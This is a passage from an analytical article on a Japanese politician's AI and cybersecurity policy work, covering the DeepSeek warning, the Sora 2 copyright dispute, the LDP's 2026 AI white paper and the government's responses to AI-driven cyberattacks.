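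At the advisory board's meeting in March 2026, the secretariat said it had seen cases where AI did not reduce working hours, and worried that using AI was becoming an end in itself. One member warned of companies where employees now finished at five instead of eight but the work was otherwise unchanged, though that would be a success for ministries that struggle to recruit people partly because of long hours. Another member complained that the ministries' reports were not detailed enough to help decide what to do next.

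Three months later, the Digital Agency's *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026) said that ministries had to reform their procedures in order to use shared systems such as Government AI effectively. This qualifies Taira's argument for the government going first. If the benefits depend on reorganising the work, companies will learn little from the government's example until ministries have done so.

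### The DeepSeek warning

Taira twice responded to a foreign AI product with a request. The first concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025. In a lecture in Okinawa, Taira said officials should refrain from using it, or at least be cautious, until concerns about data protection were resolved. The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*, citing the broadcaster NHK, dates the lecture to 1 February, while Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek dilemma* dates it to Friday, 31 January.

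Taira's objection to DeepSeek was narrower than some colleagues'. Itsunori Onodera, the LDP's policy chief, wanted people to stop downloading it because it described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory. Taira asked whether the service properly protected personal information, and said Japan's privacy regulator should act if necessary.

The regulator then pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, according to Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc*. On 6 February the secretariat of the government's digital council told ministries to consider the risks of such services and to ask the national cybersecurity centre for advice. It warned, for example, that a foreign government might censor or seize data held on servers in its territory. Taiwan had banned DeepSeek throughout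 its public sector, but Japan left the decision to each ministry.

The concern about servers applies to DeepSeek's own online service, but is weaker when an organisation runs one of the company's openly released models on its own computers. It also applies in part to services from other countries, which the May guideline took into account. Under the guideline, officials may not, in principle, enter confidential information into any cloud service that the general public can use by accepting standard terms. That rule probably protects more data than the warning did, because it does not depend on a minister noticing each new product.

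### The dispute over Sora 2

In October 2025 the government wanted a foreign company, OpenAI, to change its product, which was harder than addressing the government's own employees, as Taira had done with DeepSeek. OpenAI had released Sora 2, a tool that makes videos with sound from written instructions, and users were posting many clips on social media that imitated Japanese anime and manga. Much of the dispute was about whether OpenAI should obtain permission before using a character (opt-in) or stop only when the owner objected (opt-out).

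Events moved quickly:

- **30 September:** OpenAI released Sora 2.
- **3 October:** OpenAI's chief executive promised rights holders more control. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) gives the date.
- **6 October:** The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, as Kiuchi, who was also minister for intellectual property, announced four days later in Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).
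- **7 October:** Taira told reporters that the government would require OpenAI to comply with Japanese rules.
- **12 October:** Taira set out the government's requests on television.
- **21 October:** Taira left office.
- **27 October:** CODA, a Japanese association that fights piracy of films, anime, games and books, wrote to OpenAI.

Taira said on television that the government had asked OpenAI to switch from opt-out to opt-in. He also wanted a way to pay rights holders when people used their characters. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to delete content when rights holders requested it, and that Taira said the company had complied.

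OpenAI made its first concession three days before the government's request, so the request cannot have prompted it. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use of a character, and said that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He also praised Japan's creative output in particular. The government may still have made OpenAI act faster or go further, but the company was already under pressure from rights holders elsewhere.

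It is also unclear how much OpenAI conceded. On 10 October, Kiuchi said that the company planned an opt-out system, greater transparency about training data and stronger filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* (2025). That plan seems inconsistent with Altman's promise a week earlier. Deletion, the one request that Taira said OpenAI had met, is the least demanding for the company because the owner has to find the video and complain, by which time many people may have seen it.

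Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reported that officials had hinted they might use the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not cooperate. Copyright owners had a stronger threat because they could sue, whereas the Act sets no penalties.

CODA's letter is evidence that rights holders were not satisfied. In *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025), the association argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that nobody can escape liability by offering an opt-out later. It asked OpenAI to respond sincerely to its members' complaints and to stop training on their works without permission. The requests Taira described on television were about the videos Sora 2 produced, but CODA also objected to the copying that, in its view, had made those videos possible.

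## Back in the party: the 2026 white paper and after

After leaving the cabinet on 21 October 2025, Taira became chair of the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee and head of its national cybersecurity strategy headquarters. The cybersecurity post continued work he had done under Ishiba, when he was Japan's first minister for cybersecurity as well as Digital Minister.

Taira was still head of the cybersecurity headquarters in November 2026, after the party reshuffled its posts that September. It is less clear whether he still chairs the AI subcommittee. A new party headquarters for AI and digital society, led by the former Digital Minister Takuya Hirai, first met on 13 October. The news site 日本時事新聞 mentioned neither Taira nor his subcommittee in its report on the meeting.

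The subcommittee's main work was the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, which it issued on 19 May 2026 with an English edition. The hearings had begun two days after Taira left office. Speakers included Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Unlike in 2023, a copyright organisation and groups concerned about AI voices also spoke, but the list of speakers still has no trade union or consumer group. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who had helped write the 2024 draft law, were among the working group's seven members.

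### A country redesigned around agents

The subcommittee based its argument on the shift from generative AI that answers questions to AI agents, which receive a goal, plan the steps, use other software, check the results and decide what to do next. It argued that adding agents to existing procedures would not be enough, because laws and paperwork were written on the assumption that a human applies, checks and takes responsibility. It wanted Japan to redesign government and the economy around AI, a process it called AI transformation, or "AX".

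Current law recognises only people and legal entities as parties to a transaction. If an AI agent spends more than its owner has authorised, it may be unclear whether the owner must pay. The subcommittee asked the Digital Agency, the justice ministry and the financial regulator to study who should be responsible, but did not propose an answer.

It also argued that Japan would gain more from automation than any other country, because its population is ageing and it lacks workers. But Japan has been slow to adopt AI. According to the subcommittee, fewer than 10% of firms with under 100 employees use it, and Japan ranks 54th of 55 countries for AI use in schools. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports government figures from October 2026 that show generative AI use at 8.9% in medicine and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport. The subcommittee expected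 some of the largest benefits in these industries.

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) is not binding. The subcommittee's summary slides list the ministries it was addressing, and the economy ministry appears in ten of the 17 policy areas. Companies would notice the proposals mostly through subsidies, public contracts and guidelines.

### "AI sovereignty" and the case for specialised models

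The subcommittee used "AI sovereignty" to mean enough control and bargaining power across the whole supply chain, from chips and electricity to applications, to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company. Advocates of "sovereign AI" often want their country to have its own large general-purpose model, a goal the subcommittee considered too narrow. It wanted Japan to be able to replace a supplier or carry on without it in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. Elsewhere, it thought Japan should use the best technology available, including foreign technology.

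Japan's bargaining power would come from goods that other countries need. The subcommittee put Japan's share of the world market at 28% for chipmaking equipment, 53% for silicon wafers and 78% for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. It asked the economy ministry to support these industries and to work with the communications ministry on spreading data centres beyond the big cities.

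In May 2026 Taira argued that competing directly with the largest models would lead to defeat, and that Japan should build on robotics and on specialised models trained on its own data. His subcommittee similarly argued that a country that starts late can still compete in fields such as nursing care, where AI depends on records, routines and unwritten know-how from Japanese workplaces. It cited estimates that the Japanese market for such "vertical AI" would reach about 3 trillion yen by 2030. It also wanted subsidies for domestic middleware, the software that turns these records and know-how into a form AI can use, because a few foreign firms dominate the middleware market.

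The best argument for a large domestic model starts from two points the subcommittee conceded. The first is that general-purpose models may eventually replace specialised ones, which is why the subcommittee urged speed. The second is that specialised products depend on an underlying general model. A nursing-care system built on an American model therefore has that model's faults and is subject to its owner's terms. Even a friendly supplier may withhold its best model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Mythos from general release for security reasons.

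On self-driving cars, the subcommittee itself argued that Japanese developers should keep pace with leaders such as Tesla, Britain's Wayve and Chinese companies. It reasoned that these systems improve as they collect driving data, so if Japan falls further behind, only foreign systems will get better and Japanese carmakers could become dependent on them. Supporters of a domestic language model could make much the same argument about user data.

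They would still have to show that Japan could afford a competitive model and keep it competitive. Most of the experts Taira's team consulted in 2023 doubted that Japan could easily build one in the short term. A weaker model could serve as a reserve for government and defence if a foreign supplier withdrew, but few companies would choose it in normal times. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a good reason to fund a reserve, but a much weaker reason to fund a rival to the leading models.

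The subcommittee's proposals also fit Taira's advice less closely than its arguments do. The subcommittee wanted the economy ministry to develop a foundation model for robots that all industries could share, through a project budgeted at 387.3 billion yen for the 2026 financial year. It also wanted the ministry to have a base for AI agents by 2027 that matched the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general AI models. To meet that target, Japan would have to catch up with the leading models in little more than a year, which is little different from challenging them head-on.

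The subcommittee also wanted to present Gennai abroad as an example of AI sovereignty, because the government can choose between models. But in March 2026 all four of Gennai's chat models were American. Gennai protects the government against problems with one supplier, but it won't protect against problems with the United States until the Japanese models that the Digital Agency plans to test are good enough.

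### What only humans can do

The second shift is about work, education and research. The subcommittee used "what only humans can do" to mean the values and decisions for which people must remain responsible, not only the tasks at which they still outperform AI. This definition will not go out of date each time AI learns a new skill, but it leaves open how many people can earn a living from such responsibility.

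The subcommittee was more specific about jobs than Taira had been as minister. It expected AI agents to replace simple, repetitive office work, cited an OECD estimate that 27% of occupations are at risk of automation, and warned that inexperienced young workers would be hit hardest. It said the government must prepare retraining and stronger safety nets. Its detailed proposals include retraining, regular labour market research and better job matching at Hello Work, the public employment service. None would increase unemployment benefits or oblige employers to retrain or consult staff before replacing them with AI.

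Other proposals include seminars for small-business owners in every prefecture, AI training for 3,000 teachers in summer 2026, and about 1 trillion yen over five years for AI in scientific research.

To protect creators, the subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to press companies whose AI services often produce infringing material to explain how they are preventing it and what data they used for training. The question about training data goes beyond the requests Taira described during the Sora 2 dispute, but a company could still refuse to answer without penalty.

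### "Designing trust" and safety

The subcommittee used "designing trust" to mean combining rules with technical checks on AI and better understanding among users. It wanted to move beyond the choice between more and less regulation. Its detailed proposals reopened the question of binding law, although the slogan could be a way of avoiding that question.

The Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to examine stronger measures, including penalties, against "bad-faith" companies that ignore requests for information under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. It argued that Japan must not have less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China. A similar argument had been made for the 2024 draft law.

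The subcommittee also wanted the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. It did not ask the government to create a binding duty now in either case.

| | 2024 white paper | 2026 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the government | Establish a "minimum necessary" legal framework | Examine penalties and a possible need for reporting |
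| Companies concerned | Developers of models that pose extremely high risks | Companies that ignore requests in bad faith; operators of AI important as social infrastructure |
| Content | Legal duties on safety and transparency | Answers to official requests; reports on safety arrangements |
| Penalties | Only in the annexed draft law | In the main recommendations, for study |

The 2026 request is weaker because the government could satisfy it with a study, but the party moved closer to the 2024 draft on penalties. "Bad faith" would be hard to define. For example, a developer that withheld details of its safeguards to protect trade secrets would probably deny acting in bad faith. Neither proposal would require safety tests before a model's release.

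The subcommittee also criticised Japan's habit of legislating only after serious harm, and wanted parliament to keep updating hard law in advance. This directly challenges Hirano's defence of an Act without penalties.

The 2026 white paper's claim that the 2024 draft was the foundation of the AI Promotion Act is less convincing, because the Act includes neither the draft's special duties for designated developers nor its penalties.

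The subcommittee wanted to strengthen AISI's ability to evaluate models, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. It asked for more staff, secondments from ministries and salaries high enough to attract experts from abroad. It did not ask for a legal right to test foreign models before release.

AISI can already test models that are available to the public. In one evaluation of how well models develop attack code, the openly released model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to 日本時事新聞. For unreleased models, Japan depends on developers' cooperation and publications. The subcommittee asked the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates government cybersecurity work, to collect and analyse those publications.

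In 2024 Taira's team gave one sentence to the danger of losing control over AGI and made no recommendations about it. This time the subcommittee wanted the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit particularly powerful models and how to contain them if they became a threat. Its domestic plans for serious malfunctions covered gathering information, working with operators of critical infrastructure and warning the public, but gave no one the power to shut down a dangerous system. It also asked the economy ministry to set up an expert panel on registration, liability, safety standards and insurance for AI robots.

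### AI that finds software flaws

Taira had a more direct role in cybersecurity law than in the AI Promotion Act. He was the responsible minister when the Diet passed the Cyber Response Capability Enhancement Act in May 2025. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and allows the authorities to disable attackers' systems. Most of it took effect on 1 October 2026, but its chapters on using communications data are not due to take effect until November 2027.

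AI models that find unknown flaws in software help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its AI for 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 organisations. In April 2026, it emerged that the AI model Mythos could find many unknown flaws in major software by itself. On 14 May, the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters under Taira warned that attackers were adopting AI and that threats from states were growing.

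In the white paper five days later, the AI subcommittee asked the National Cybersecurity Office to start checking government and infrastructure systems for flaws without waiting for the new law to take effect. It also asked the financial regulator to set up a joint scheme with the industry, in which banks and other firms would use AI to look for weaknesses, practise responding to AI-driven attacks and share early warnings.

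The government drew up its own programme, Project YATA-Shield, the same month. On 31 July, Prime Minister Takaichi told the government's cybersecurity headquarters, which is separate from the Liberal Democratic Party's, to strengthen its response to advanced AI. The subcommittee's slides from April contain similar proposals and could have influenced the programme, but the news about Mythos had given the government a separate reason to act. Project Glasswing Japan, an effort in finance, is harder to connect to Taira because neither the white paper nor Takaichi's instructions mention it by name.

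By October 2026, Japanese companies were suffering a wave of break-ins and leaks of personal data. On 9 October, Taira told the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters that the country was in a state of emergency. Two weeks later he gave Takaichi a set of proposals warning of an "AI saturation attack", in which AI finds and exploits flaws in more systems at once than defenders can handle. The Liberal Democratic Party headquarters called for:

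- a response headquarters led by the prime minister's office;
- direct lines to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the use of AI to check government systems;
- pay that could attract top security specialists to government;
- readier use of inspections and orders against companies that report large leaks late;
- a study of making the My Number card, the state identity card, compulsory;
- a study of using domestic communications data if foreign-related data proved insufficient.

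The government took up part of this. The communications minister called the five proposals for his ministry extremely important, but both study groups he cited had started work before he received the proposals. On 6 November, Takaichi presented a four-part emergency package and ordered a study of amending the cyber law, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). She wanted critical infrastructure operators to report attacks within hours if possible, and told the cybersecurity minister to study how the government could detect suspicious traffic to private companies.

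The cabinet also released about 10 billion yen. The police received 4.1 billion, the Digital Agency received 3.8 billion, and the Cabinet Secretariat received 2 billion to find flaws in important government systems using AI. About 90% of the Digital Agency's money was for a shared government IT service that had been breached.

Takaichi did not mention the response headquarters. Taira, still head of the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters, defended the idea in an interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai on 7 November. He compared the situation to the pandemic and to natural disasters, for which the government routinely sets up a headquarters, and said that voters were asking him whether their bank deposits were safe. A headquarters could help ministries act together after a major attack, but it is less obviously suited to a long series of break-ins at separate companies,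 which has no clear end.

According to the interview's headline, the government can now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happens. Such cooperation would give Japan information that it cannot compel companies to provide under the AI Promotion Act. It would help least with an unwilling company, and his subcommittee had proposed studying penalties for such cases.

The government has begun to consider changes to the Act. On 26 October 2026, its expert panel on AI strategy discussed a draft vision of "AX" in 2030, in which the state provides support without waiting for people to apply. 日本時事新聞 reported plans for working groups on indicators and on amending the Act. The amendment group would give supporters of penalties a chance to argue for them, but the government has not committed to introducing penalties.
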